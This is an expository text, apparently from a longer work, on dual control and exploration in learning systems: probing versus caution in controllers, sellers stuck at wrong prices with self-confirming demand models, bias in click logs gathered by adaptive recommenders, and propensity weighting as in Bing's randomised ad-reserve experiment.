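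Engineers can also put a reward for information into the cost. One natural choice is to reward the ratio of the old variance to the new one, which is 1 + u²P/σ². If the weight on the ratio is ρσ², the best action for the next step becomes

u = −b̂y/(b̂² + (1 − ρ)P)

With ρ = 0 this is the cautious action, and with ρ = 1 it is the certainty-equivalent one, so in this system certainty equivalence amounts to caution plus a particular weight on information. In the numerical example, ρ = 0.5 gives −0.67, which is about the best action with two steps to go. But the action is sensitive to ρ. At ρ = 1.2 it is −10, and from 1.25 upwards there is no best action, because the reward grows faster than the cost. The formula also gives zero whenever b̂ is zero and ρ is below 1, so it fails to probe when the estimate gives no indication of the sign. Penalising the remaining variance directly avoids this,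 but the cost function can then have several local minima, and the controller has to search for the best action numerically.

The same idea is common in machine learning, where the reward is called an exploration bonus. Dayan and Sejnowski (1996), in *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, derived such bonuses from a form of dual control. Their method models what the learner doesn't know and uses that uncertainty to drive exploration. They tested it on mazes whose barriers could move, so a route that was once blocked might be worth trying again. Most bonuses have less theory behind them. *Local-Global Learning of Interpretable Control Policies* (2025) describes the exploration strategies of reinforcement learning as somewhat ad hoc, and dual control as the formal answer to how much exploration a task warrants. A recent dual control design, *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments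 via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026), steers a system towards an unknown best operating point. The function it minimises includes the predicted uncertainty about where that point is, which it estimates with an ensemble of models.

Limited look-ahead needs no invented reward, since the value of information comes out of the calculation, as it did in the table, but it requires more computation. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, looked ahead to the end of the task but approximated the future cost by a quadratic around a planned path. A run of 20 steps with three state variables and six unknown parameters took about 45 seconds on a mainframe of the time. Cervin (1998), in *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, used a small neural network to approximate the solution for an integrator with a drifting b, and the resulting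 controller performed much better than the cautious and certainty-equivalent ones. Lindoff, Holst and Wittenmark (1999), in *Analysis of Approximations to Dual Control*, compared several approximations and concluded that the successful ones take into account how the parameters may change in future, which a perturbation or a fixed lower limit doesn't do.

### When probing pays

Bar-Shalom and Tse split the expected cost into deterministic, caution and probing parts. The deterministic part ignores uncertainty. The caution part covers uncertainty that the next action can't reduce, though the action can increase how much that uncertainty adds to the expected cost. The probing part covers uncertainty that will remain when later decisions are made, which a larger action now would reduce.

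They then measured how much this helps on a process like the tank, with a constant push away from the target and a small penalty for control effort in most cases. The task had two steps, and they tried seven combinations of settings. For each combination, they drew b from the controller's prior distribution 10,000 times and compared average losses, giving every controller the same random numbers. Every controller took the optimal second action given what it had learned, so any difference came from the first action.

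In six of the seven cases, the probing controller did slightly worse than a simpler one that allowed for uncertainty but not for future learning. In one typical case, the average cost was 17.18 for the certainty-equivalent controller, 12.53 for the simpler controller and 12.65 for the probing controller, and the lowest possible was 12.50. Most of the improvement over the certainty-equivalent controller therefore came from caution. Every controller had to counteract the constant disturbance, and learned about b in the process.

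The seventh case started with an estimate of zero for b. The certainty-equivalent controller, the simpler controller, and two rival learning methods all chose a first action of zero, learned nothing about b, and chose zero again at the second step. Their average cost was 24.10. The probing controller's first action was 2.40, and its cost was 18.70. The best first action was smaller, at 1.67, and reduced the cost to 17.60.

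Bar-Shalom and Tse concluded that none of the methods was superior in general. They reasonably attributed some of this result to the short task, since a controller with two steps can use what it learns only once. In *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement* (1985), a summary of his later work, Bar-Shalom classifies problems by whether caution or probing dominates, as a guide to where a sophisticated controller is worth using. One application was a missile that steers partly to get measurements that will distinguish its target from a decoy.

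In some problems probing has no value. If b is known and only the level is uncertain, pumping moves the level by a known amount and doesn't change the uncertainty. Bar-Shalom and Tse proved in 1974 that certainty equivalence is optimal in linear problems with quadratic costs when actions can't affect uncertainty. They also argued that the converse holds, but Wang and colleagues report that Derpich and Yüksel found an error in that argument and a counterexample to the converse. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) still states the theorem in both directions.

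Wang and colleagues add a reason why the converse can fail for a single decision. An action may change what the controller knows without changing the expected future cost. Suppose that cost were b̂² + P. Learning lowers P, but it also makes the next estimate vary, and on average b̂² rises by exactly as much as P falls. They prove that a future cost V has this property exactly when it satisfies

∂V/∂P = ½ ∂²V/∂b̂²

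which is the equation physicists use for the spread of heat. They also split more general future costs into a part that satisfies the equation and a remainder that carries the whole incentive to explore.

### Probing within limits

Probing accepts a loss now for a gain later, and in an aircraft or a chemical plant the loss may be an accident. Roger Nussbaum's control law, for example, stabilises an integrator when the sign of b is unknown by sweeping the feedback through ever larger positive and negative values until the level comes under control. Åström simulated it and warned that it can produce quite violent actions, and said he had chosen the simulation's starting conditions with some care. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems raise the more general difficulty that a controller that learns in operation relies on its current model for safety at every step, including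 the early steps when the model is poor.

The usual response is to allow probing only within set limits. Suppose the tank's operator rejects any action with a worse expected squared deviation at the next step than leaving the pump off. Every action between 0 and −0.8 is then allowed. This range includes the best two-step action, about −0.7, and an action at its edge, −0.8, would cut the variance of b to 0.61. *Suboptimal Dual Control Algorithms* combines two-step look-ahead with a limit on the size of the control signal. The Max Planck group uses predictive control, which plans several steps ahead subject to explicit constraints. It has tested an approximate dual controller on simulated buildings, where the controller learns how a building responds while accounting for electricity prices, weather and occupancy.

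A limit on the average outcome is a weak form of safety. If b were −2, which is unlikely but possible in the example, an action of −0.8 would push the level from 1 to 2.6. Ruling that out requires a firm bound on b. The Max Planck group notes that tight bounds are hard to obtain and that designing for every possibility within loose bounds reduces performance.

Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, starts from such a bound and needs no probabilities for b. His controller knows how the process behaves by itself but knows only a set of possible effects for its one input, and the set can include both positive and negative effects. He proves that, for every effect in the set and every disturbance, the expected total cost stays below a fixed multiple of the summed squares of the disturbances. While the controller has too little data, it randomises its input, so the input can be large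 enough to be informative without favouring one direction. Once it has enough data, it stops randomising and becomes a certainty-equivalent controller. His earlier paper, *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025), gave an explicit formula for the optimal cost in a different class of processes.

In Rantzer's simulation, an unstable process starts close to a state from which it would settle by itself. For the first three steps the controller does nothing and learns nothing, because exploring there isn't worthwhile. It randomises its input only at the fourth step, which is enough to learn the input's effect quickly. The guarantee covers the accumulated cost, so it doesn't rule out a single large excursion. Rantzer has not yet extended it to several inputs or to a process whose own behaviour is also unknown.

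## A seller that estimates demand from its own prices

A shop that sets prices with a demand model, and updates the model from its own sales, faces a dual control problem, because each price both earns money and produces data. Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, cite a Boston Consulting Group report which found that firms in many industries charge whatever price looks best under current estimates, and that pricing executives usually don't experiment. A seller that prices this way can retrain repeatedly and still settle on a wrong model, because each new sale is consistent with it.

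### A wrong model that predicts correctly

Suppose a shop sells 10 − p units a day on average at price p, and the units cost it nothing. Revenue is p(10 − p), so the best price is 5, which sells 5 units and earns 25. The owner wrongly believes that demand is 16 − 4p, which makes 2 look like the best price, so the owner charges 2 and expects to sell 8 units a day. The shop does sell 8, because 10 − 2 is also 8. It earns 16 a day, as the owner forecast, and forgoes 9 without any sign that something is wrong.

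An unlucky start is enough to produce this belief. Suppose the owner charges 1 for a day and then 3 for a day. Average sales at those prices are 9 and 7, but by chance the shop sells 12 and 4. The line through these two points predicts sales of 16 − 4p at price p, so the owner now charges 2. That is also the average of the prices so far, and in a regression a point at the average price has no effect on the slope. Further sales of about 8 only make the owner more certain of the sales to expect at 2. Random variation in later sales will move the price a little, but small price changes provide little information about the slope. If σ² is the variance of daily sales, the variance of the estimated slope is roughly σ² divided by the sum of squared deviations of the prices from their average. That sum almost stops growing once the prices bunch together.

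A few days at a price of 3 would expose the mistake, since the model predicts 4 sales a day and the shop would average 7. But according to the model, a day at 3 earns 12 instead of 16, so the owner expects the experiment to lose 4 a day when it would actually bring in an extra 5.

The shop's records, unlike the thermostat's log, contain no confounding, because the owner sets each price before the day's chance fluctuations. Ordinary regression would find the right line if prices kept varying, but retraining removes that variation.

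An estimate is self-confirming if it correctly predicts the outcome of the action it recommends. The true model always has this property, but so do many others. For every price p between 0 and 10, the demand line with intercept 2(10 − p) and slope −(10 − p)/p recommends that price and predicts its sales correctly. For example, the line for a price of 8 has intercept 4 and slope −1/4. Only one of these lines is the true demand line. Economists and statisticians call it incomplete learning when a learner settles on a wrong estimate and stops improving.

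A self-confirming estimate does no harm if the goal is to hit a known target. If the owner wanted to sell exactly 8 units a day, any self-confirming estimate would give the right price, because its prediction of 8 sales at that price would be correct. Den Boer and Zwart (2014) use this contrast in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing* to explain why pricing is harder than hitting a target. The price that maximises revenue depends on the slope of demand, and sales at a single price don't reveal that slope.

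### Who proved what

In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974), Michael Rothschild showed that even a seller that values information correctly may stop learning and, with positive probability, never find the best price. The seller in his model chooses from a finite set of prices, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises expected discounted profit over an infinite future.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose one price reliably earns 16 a day, another earns either 21 or 11 on average, and each day's delay makes money worth 1% less. If one day's trial could reveal the second price's true average, the trial would be worthwhile as long as the seller thought the chance of 21 was above about 1%. Real trials are noisy, which raises that threshold, and a run of bad days can push the seller's belief below it even if the true average is 21. The seller then abandons the price for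 good. This policy is still the best on average across all the possibilities the seller considered. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) remarks that this may be little comfort, since a seller faces only one actual market. The paper also credits Andrew McLennan with showing that the problem remains when the seller can choose any price within a range. He proved this for a seller who knows that one of two linear demand curves is the true one.

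Control theorists found the same problem in a more general setting. Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, studied a system that moves randomly between states, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the controller's action. The controller has a finite list of candidate models, each paired with a policy. At every step it picks the model under which the record so far is most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate) and takes the action that model's policy prescribes. Borkar and Varaiya proved that, if the true model is on the list, the estimate converges to a model that correctly predicts how the system behaves under that model's own policy, though its other predictions may be wrong. Petr Mandl had shown in 1974 that the estimate converges to the true model if every pair of candidates makes different predictions for every state and action. This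 condition is demanding. A list containing the demand curves 10 − p and 16 − 4p violates it, because both predict the same demand at a price of 2.

In regression, certainty equivalence can converge to the wrong action in a linear system with two unknown parameters, where the aim is to steer the output to a target. Taylor and Anderson (1976), in *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties of Least Squares Estimates*, simulated this case and found that the actions converged to the right value. Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, proved that for some parameter values, and under specific conditions on the starting actions and the permitted range, the actions converge with positive probability to a wrong value at the edge of that range.

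den Boer and Zwart carried the argument over to pricing and dropped those conditions. They assumed that average demand falls linearly with price, that sales vary around it with a normal distribution of constant variance, and that the best price lies strictly inside the permitted range. They proved that a certainty-equivalent seller may charge the maximum price from the third period onwards, forever. The probability of this may be tiny, and a real manager would presumably notice and raise the maximum. Their simulations are more worrying, because they suggest that prices can also settle inside the range and that the price they settle on is practically never the best one.

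Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, showed that learning can fail even when the action is not at the edge of its range. In their basic model, the response is θx plus normal noise, where x is the action and θ is unknown, and the policy sets x by a steadily increasing function of the estimate of θ. If the estimate makes x zero, the response is pure noise and the estimate stops changing. They proved that the estimate converges to this uninformative value with positive probability. In a simulation with a true θ of 2.5, the estimate settled near 1 in about 20% of 2,000 runs.

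*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) includes a model in which the probability that a seller gets stuck can be calculated exactly. The seller offers a price to one customer at a time and knows that the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. It charges the price with the highest expected revenue under its current beliefs. The two lines cross at a price of 1, where both give a 50% chance of a sale, so the customer's response at that price doesn't help the seller tell which line is correct. The seller charges exactly 1 when it gives the second line a probability of two thirds, and Harrison and colleagues proved that its belief can approach this value but never jump across it.

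Suppose the seller starts out 50% sure that the second line is true. If it is, the seller always gets stuck, because its belief would have to pass two thirds on the way to certainty. If the first line is true, the seller gets stuck half the time. On every sale from then on, a stuck seller loses about 6% of the best possible revenue in the one case and 8% in the other.

These results come from proofs and simulated sales. It is hard to tell how often real sellers are stuck, because a log with hardly any price variation doesn't show what other prices would have earned.

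### Why learning has to cost something

Regret is the expected revenue a seller loses compared with charging the best price from the start. A seller stuck at a wrong price loses the same amount every day, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of days, T. Better policies reduce regret to the order of √T, which no policy can improve on in general.

The shop's arithmetic gives the intuition. At a price of 5 + d it earns 25 − d² on average, so its regret R is the sum of the squared distances of its prices from 5. But the same squared distances are what reveals the slope. The variance of the estimated slope is therefore at least about σ²/R, and a seller that has lost little revenue knows little about the slope. Near the true line, an error in the slope shifts the recommended price by about 2.5 times as much, which costs about 6.25σ²/R on the next day. If R grows by 6.25σ²/R a day, then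 R² grows by about 12.5σ² a day, and after T days

R ≈ 3.5σ√T

With σ = 2, that is about 71 after 100 days and 707 after 10,000 days, or 2.8% and 0.28% of the best possible revenue. The total loss keeps growing, but the loss per day shrinks towards zero.

An owner who always charged 5 would lose nothing here, but would lose a fixed amount every day under most other demand lines. The lower bound applies to the worst case over all the lines the seller considers possible. Keskin and Zeevi proved it in 2014 for linear demand with independent noise. *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2023) obtains the same √T bound from a set of demand curves that all cross at one price, which is also the best price under one of them. To learn which curve is true, a seller has to charge a different price, which loses revenue if the crossing price is the best one.

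### Forcing prices to vary, but less and less

Since some loss is unavoidable, the practical question is how much to experiment and when. den Boer and Zwart's method, controlled variance pricing, starts with two different prices and then repeats these steps:

1. Fit the demand model to all sales so far.
2. Find the price that would be best if the fitted model were exactly true.
3. Charge it, provided the variance of all prices, including this one, stays above a limit that falls over time.
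4. Otherwise, charge the best price outside a "taboo interval" around the average of past prices.

For linear demand, the limit after t days can be c/√t, where c is a constant the seller chooses. With c = 1, the shop that began with prices of 1 and 3 may charge 2 on days three and four, because the first two prices still provide enough variance. On day five, charging 2 again would lower the variance to 0.40, below the limit of 0.45. The taboo interval then runs from about 1.46 to 2.54. At a price of 2.54, the wrong model predicts 5.8 sales, while the true average is 7.5. One such day provides little evidence when sales are noisy, but the method keeps forcing such prices as long as the estimated best price stays near the average of past prices.

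After t days, the half-width of the interval is roughly proportional to t^(−1/4), so the forced deviation halves each time the number of days grows sixteenfold. Den Boer and Zwart proved that the estimates converge to the truth and that regret grows no faster than √T times a logarithmic factor, for linear demand with normal noise. Their bound for a broader class of demand models is slightly weaker, with T raised to a power just above ½.

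In their 2014 paper, Keskin and Zeevi found general conditions under which a policy achieves this. The sum of squared deviations of prices from their average must grow at least as fast as √t, and the sum of squared departures from the price that currently looks best must grow no faster than √t. Many schedules meet both conditions, such as using two test prices, fixed in advance, on a number of days proportional to √t. In one simulation, they varied how much information the seller had to collect. Regret grew roughly as T^0.70 when the requirement was too high (t^(3/4)) and as T^0.80 when it was far too low (log t).

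With several products, the direction of the price changes also matters. A shop that always raises and lowers the prices of tea and coffee together learns how sales respond to the joint change, but not how many customers would switch if only coffee became more expensive. Keskin and Zeevi's method therefore varies prices in as many independent directions as there are products.

If the seller knows that only two demand models are possible, as in Harrison and colleagues' example, the total loss can stay below a fixed amount however long the seller operates. The seller can achieve this by keeping its price a minimum distance from the one at which both models predict the same demand, or by charging a test price whenever its beliefs come close to the point where learning stops. In their simulations, the second method with well-chosen settings lost the equivalent of about four customers' revenue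 over 2,000 customers.

### Favouring models that predict higher reward

P. R. Kumar and Arthur Becker took a different approach that schedules no experiments. It starts from the fact that a self-confirming model can underestimate the best achievable reward but can't overestimate it. Such a model correctly predicts the reward of the policy it recommends as best, and the true best policy earns at least that much. In the shop, the wrong line puts the best revenue at 16, when it is really 25. An overly optimistic owner would discover the error by charging the recommended price, just as an overly optimistic lender discovers it by making loans.

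Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, proposed to offset the pessimism with a deliberate bias in the other direction. Mete, Singh and Kumar, in *The RBMLE method for Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule as follows. At time t, choose the model θ that maximises

ℓ(θ; t) + w(t)·g(J*(θ))

and act as if it were true. Here ℓ is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the record, J*(θ) is the best average reward achievable if θ were true, and g is any positive increasing function. The weight w(t) must grow without limit, so that optimism eventually overcomes any early bad luck. It must also grow more slowly than t, so that evidence wins in the end. Kumar and Becker proved that the long-run average reward then equals what a controller who knew the true model would get.

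Suppose the shop's owner considers only two lines, 10 − p (the true one) and 16 − 4p, and σ is 2. The two unlucky days favour the wrong line by 2.25 in log-likelihood, and sales at a price of 2 never change this, because both lines predict the same sales at that price. If g leaves revenue unchanged, the bias adds 25w to the true line's score and 16w to the other's. If w exceeds 0.25, the owner switches to the true line and charges 5. The wrong line predicts no sales at that price, so a few days of selling about 5 units each are enough to rule it out.

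If demand were really 16 − 4p instead, the optimistic owner would try a price of 5, sell nothing and go back to 2. As w grows, the owner would try 5 again, but less and less often, because each failure adds to the evidence against that price.

Kumar and Becker's result concerns the average over an infinite future and doesn't establish how much a controller loses while it learns. Almost forty years later, Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020) showed in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* that, for systems with finitely many states and actions, a version with w(t) proportional to log t has regret of order log T. The proof needs a large enough constant in front of log t, and how large depends on the gap in reward between the best and second-best policies, which an engineer would seldom know in advance. Finding the model with the highest score can also be hard,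 and Mete and colleagues list an efficient method as an open problem. The general principle, now called optimism in the face of uncertainty, has spread widely in machine learning, including to preference training for language models.

The rates depend on what the seller or controller already knows:

| Situation | Policy | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong price that the seller never leaves | Certainty equivalence, once stuck | T |
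| Linear demand, height and slope unknown | Shrinking price variation | √T, up to a logarithmic factor |
| Linear demand, average sales at one price known | Shrinking price variation | log T |
| Two possible demand models | Avoiding the price where they agree | Bounded |
| Finitely many states and actions | Reward-biased likelihood | log T |

### When sellers need little or no experimentation

The log T rate for a seller who knows its sales at one price comes from Keskin and Zeevi's 2014 paper. They were thinking of banks, which often keep the interest rate on a loan unchanged for long periods and so know very well how many customers accept it. Similarly, a shop owner who has charged 2 for years knows that the shop sells 8 units at that price, and only has to estimate the slope of demand. Sales at the best price of 5 help with that estimate, because 5 is 3 away from the known point. Earning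 and learning therefore no longer conflict, except near the old price, where a certainty-equivalent seller can still get stuck. To avoid this, the seller needs a small amount of forced variation. The result also assumes that the old price was not already the best one.

Sometimes a policy avoids the uninformative price without being designed to. Harrison and colleagues give an example with two S-shaped demand curves that cross at a price of 0.95. As the seller's belief shifts from one curve to the other, the price that looks best jumps from 0.87 to 3.12, skipping 0.95, so the seller learns quickly. Keskin and Zeevi proved in 2017 that, in their basic model, certainty equivalence always finds the truth if no estimate the learner considers possible would lead to an uninformative action.

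Changes in demand don't always get a stuck learner moving again. Keskin and Zeevi repeated their simulation with a true θ that moved slowly up and down between 2.5 and 4.5, and about 20% of the runs again got stuck. When the action is zero, the response doesn't depend on θ, so the learner can't detect a change in θ. Learning resumed only if θ kept moving away from the stuck estimate fast enough. They also proposed a remedy without forced experiments, in which the learner adaptively limits how much past data it uses.

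Changes in the seller's costs are more useful, because they move the price. If each unit costs c, the price that looks best contains the term c/2. *Risk-Sensitive Learning and Pricing for Demand Response* (2016) derives a rule of this form for an electricity company. If the shop's unit cost varied from day to day with a standard deviation of 1, its prices would vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. With σ = 2, the standard error of the slope would then be about 0.4 after 100 days and 0.04 after 10,000, without any deliberate experiments. But the paper warns that its rule can stop learning too early and gives a numerical example, so a seller should check how much its prices actually vary.

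Cost changes also have to be unrelated to demand, or they bring confounding back. On a hot afternoon, electricity is expensive to generate and customers want more, so a company that leaves the weather out of its model may conclude that higher prices don't reduce demand. Differences between customers raise the same problem. If a bank quotes one rate to students and another to pensioners, a difference in how many accept could come from the rate or from the customers, so the bank would still need outside variation in the rate within each group.

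## Recommender and advertising systems that learn from what they chose to show

A streaming service or search engine has far more items than anyone will look at, so a model picks a few for each user and ranks them. Engineers then train the next model on the clicks. They want to know how much each user would enjoy each item, but the click log records only how users responded to the items the system showed them, in the positions it chose.

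A system's choice of what to show distorts its data in two ways. Exposure bias occurs when an item has no clicks because nobody saw it, so it looks the same in the log as an item nobody would want. Position bias occurs when an item gets more clicks because it is near the top of the list. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) approximates the effect of position by multiplying an item's appeal by n^(−0.8), where n is its rank, so the second item keeps 57% of its appeal and the tenth keeps 16%.

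### How an early ranking error preserves itself

Suppose a news site lists two articles. In the top position, 10% of readers would click article A and 15% would click article B. In second position, either article would get 57% of those clicks. The first model has little data and wrongly puts A on top, so 10% of readers click A and 8.6% click B. A model that ranks articles by click rate and ignores position will then rank A higher and leave it on top. Data from more readers would make the two click rates more precise but would not correct the ranking. B would overtake A from second place only if more than 17% of readers would click it in the top position.

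If the first model had put B on top, B would have had 15% and A 5.7%, and that order would have lasted too. The data confirm whichever order came first, much as the shop's sales confirmed whichever demand line it had used to set its price.

Engineers can divide out the effect of position if they know it, but they can't learn it from a log in which A is always on top, because a strong position effect and a weak article B would produce the same figures. Showing B on top to a random sample of readers would let them distinguish the two. If the page has room for only one article, the error is even harder to correct, because B gets no readers and the model's estimate of it never changes.

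### Why the averages come out too low

Most systems drop an item only after it has done badly. Even if position has no effect and the log is accurate, this makes observed click rates too low on average.

Take a new item that half of all users would click. The system shows it once, and shows it a second time only if the first user clicked. Half the time the first user doesn't click, and the item's record ends at 0 out of 1. A quarter of the time the first user clicks and the second doesn't, which makes 1 out of 2. In the remaining quarter both click. The expected observed rate is

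½ × 0 + ¼ × ½ + ¼ × 1 = 0.375

although the true rate is 0.5. After the first showing, the average record is still correct, because half the records stand at 0 and half at 1. The second showing then brings the lucky records down to 0.75 on average, but the unlucky ones stay at 0 because the system has stopped collecting data on them. The lender who never lends to a group it misjudges has the same problem.

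With a thousand such items, the system would make 1,000 first showings and about 500 second ones, and collect about 750 clicks, which gives the correct rate of 0.5 clicks per showing. The bias appears only when the system calculates a separate rate for each item, because a record that ended early then counts as much as a longer one. But a ranking system needs these separate rates to compare items.

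Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved a general version. Suppose a system chooses repeatedly among several options, and each option's results are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Then the expected observed average of every option is at or below its true average, provided the system's selection rule meets two conditions:

- **Exploit.** If the system would choose an option with a given average, it would also choose it with a higher one, all else being equal.
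- **Independence of irrelevant options.** When the system doesn't choose an option, that option's past results have no influence on which of the others it chooses.

If there are only two options, the first condition is enough. The bias is zero only if the number of times the system chooses an option doesn't depend on that option's results.

The example above is a special case of a formula in their paper. A system shows items 1 and 2 once each, then gives a third showing to the item with the better record, or to item 1 if they are tied. If the true click rates are μ₁ and μ₂, the bias in item 1's observed rate is

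−½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂

If everyone clicks item 2, then μ₂ is 1 and the system shows item 1 again only if its first user clicked it. With μ₁ = 0.5, the bias is −0.125, so the expected estimate of μ₁ is again 0.375.

The theorem covers several standard methods, including the greedy rule of always choosing the option with the best average so far. It probably doesn't cover most modern recommenders, which use clicks on one item to judge similar ones. If a thriller gets few clicks, such a system may show a comedy instead of another thriller, which violates the second condition. The averages may still be biased, but the theorem no longer guarantees the direction of the bias.

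Each item's average is too low when averaged over all possible logs, but the item at the top of a ranking is probably overrated because it has often been lucky. Both can happen because the lucky item differs from one log to the next.

In a simulation with two options whose true averages were 1 and 0.75, Nie and colleagues found that the greedy rule produced a bias of −0.29 after 8 choices and still −0.2 after 1,000, because it stopped trying options that had started badly. When the system chose at random 10% of the time, the bias nearly disappeared in long runs. Their correction, which accounts for the selection rule, left 2% to 18% of the bias in short runs, but it requires engineers to know the rule exactly and add some randomness to it.

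### Weighting clicks by the chance of a showing

A more general correction uses the propensity, which is the probability with which the deployed policy chose the item it showed. Write p(a|x) for the probability that the deployed policy shows item a to visitor x, and q(a|x) for the same probability under a new policy that engineers want to assess. Let r(x, a) be the chance that visitor x clicks item a, and let yᵢ be 1 if visitor i clicked and 0 otherwise. Inverse-propensity weighting estimates the new policy's click rate from n logged visits as

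(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ · q(aᵢ|xᵢ)/p(aᵢ|xᵢ)

To see why it works, take a single visitor x and average over the items the deployed policy might have shown:

Σₐ p(a|x) · r(x, a) · q(a|x)/p(a|x) = Σₐ q(a|x) · r(x, a)

The old policy's probabilities cancel, and what remains is the click rate that the new policy would have had with this visitor.

Suppose a site gets 10,000 visits and on each one randomly shows either item A, with 95% probability, or item B, with 5%. The true click rates are 4% for A and 6% for B, so on average the log will contain 380 clicks on A and 30 on B. To estimate what would happen if the site always showed B, engineers ignore the clicks on A and give each click on B a weight of 1/0.05, or 20. This gives 600 clicks per 10,000 visits, or 6%. For A, the weight is 1/0.95, which gives 400 clicks, or 4%.

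Dividing each item's clicks by its showings would have given the same answers here. The weights make a difference when the system treats visitors differently. Suppose there are another 10,000 visits from keener users, who click A 20% of the time and B 24%, and the system shows them B only 1% of the time:

| Visitors | Showings of A | Clicks on A | Showings of B | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
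| Casual | 9,500 | 380 (4%) | 500 | 30 (6%) |
| Keen | 9,900 | 1,980 (20%) | 100 | 24 (24%) |
| All | 19,400 | 2,360 (12.2%) | 600 | 54 (9%) |

B is better for both groups, but A has the higher overall click rate because most of the people who saw B were casual visitors. Dividing each click by the probability of the choice that led to it gives B 30/0.05 + 24/0.01 = 3,000 clicks, or 15% of 20,000 visits, and A 2,400, or 12%. Both weighted rates are correct, and the engineers can calculate them without knowing which visitors were keen, as long as the system logged the probability of each choice.

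If the system had never shown B to keen visitors, the weighted estimate for B would be 600 clicks in 20,000 visits, or 3%, as though no keen visitor would ever click it. The log would have no data on how keen visitors respond to B, so B's true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 53%. The method therefore requires overlap, which means the deployed policy must sometimes choose every item that the new policy might choose. A recommender that always shows the item with the highest score has propensities of 1 and 0, so weighting can't assess a policy that would show anything else.

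Small propensities cause a different problem. For an item with click rate r and constant propensity p, the variance of the estimate is

(r/p − r²)/n

In the first example, the standard error is 0.2 percentage points for A and 1.1 for B. If the site had shown B to only one visitor in a thousand, about ten people would have seen it, and each click would add ten percentage points to the estimate. More than half of such logs would contain no clicks on B, so the estimate would be 0%. In the rest, it would be 10% or more. The estimate is correct on average over many logs, but poor for any single log. In Nie and colleagues' simulations, weighting removed the bias, but the weighted estimates had a mean squared error 2.4 to 4 times that of the uncorrected averages.

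### A test on live search traffic

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, used this kind of weighting on the system that places advertisements on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They began by showing how misleading its ordinary logs could be. They wanted to know whether a popular ad at the top of the page affects clicks on the ad below it, and compared two groups of 2,000 pages:

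| Predicted click rate of top ad | Clicks on second ad, all pages | Second ad predicted weak | Second ad predicted strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| 15% or more | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Across all pages, the second ad seems to get more clicks when the top ad is popular, but this effect seems to reverse once the pages are split by how popular the system expected the second ad to be. The most likely explanation is confounding by the user's intention. People looking to buy something click more on every ad, and their searches also raise the system's predictions for both ads. But Bottou and colleagues warned that some other unrecorded factor could reverse the conclusion again.

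They therefore added random variation to the reserves, the minimum scores ads need to appear above the search results. For each page in the experiment, the system multiplied the reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. They collected 22 million result pages over five weeks and weighted them to estimate how many ads and clicks and how much revenue other reserves would have produced.

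An equal share of traffic ran during the same weeks with reserves about 18% lower, and the estimates closely matched what happened there. The randomised system showed slightly more ads above the search results than the unmodified one, but the differences in clicks and revenue weren't statistically significant.

The estimates became very uncertain for reserves outside the range tested in the experiment. To limit the effect of rare pages with huge weights, the researchers discarded any page whose weight exceeded a threshold and calculated how much bias this could introduce. They also extended the range by basing the weights on the probability of the page instead of the multiplier. This works because users see the ads and not the reserves, and many multipliers lead to the same page. If 22% of the multipliers in the experiment would have produced a given page and 34% would do so under a new setting,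 each view of that page gets a weight of 34/22, or about 1.5, whichever multiplier produced it.

A further refinement uses a model to predict clicks under the new policy. Engineers then use weighting only to estimate how far those predictions are off. Large weights do less harm when the model is accurate, because the errors they multiply are small, and the weighted errors still correct the estimate on average even if the model is inaccurate.

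The usual alternative is an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new system and the rest keep the old one. *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (2021), which takes an industry perspective, calls such experiments the gold standard, but notes that companies can run only a few at once and that the results may not hold when conditions change. At Bing, a test took a couple of months and required fully implementing the new system. With a randomised log, by contrast, engineers can assess many settings that nobody has deployed.

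The Bing experiment measured only immediate reactions, though. If a site shows too many irrelevant ads, users may gradually learn to ignore all ads, and advertisers may change their bids. Because the system randomised each page separately, the same user could see pages from every setting, so the experiment couldn't trace such slow changes to any one setting. Bottou and colleagues explicitly assumed that no such changes occurred. Their experiment is good evidence that weighting can correct a log, but it doesn't show what happens to a system and its users over many rounds of retraining.

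### Simulating many rounds of retraining

Most of what researchers know about long-term effects comes from simulations. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that decides whether to recommend one item to each of 1,000 users in two groups, and switched on the feedback loops they had classified one at a time.

In one run, the model learned only from users to whom it had recommended the item. Its errors soon vanished for the group that received more recommendations but lasted much longer for the other group. They eventually vanished there too, because noise in the data occasionally led the system to explore by accident, recommending the item to people it would normally have passed over. In another run, users left if they got no recommendation, and newcomers tended to resemble the users already there. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. A third feedback loop was beneficial,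 because new data on what one group's members clicked corrected the platform's initial underestimate of their interest.

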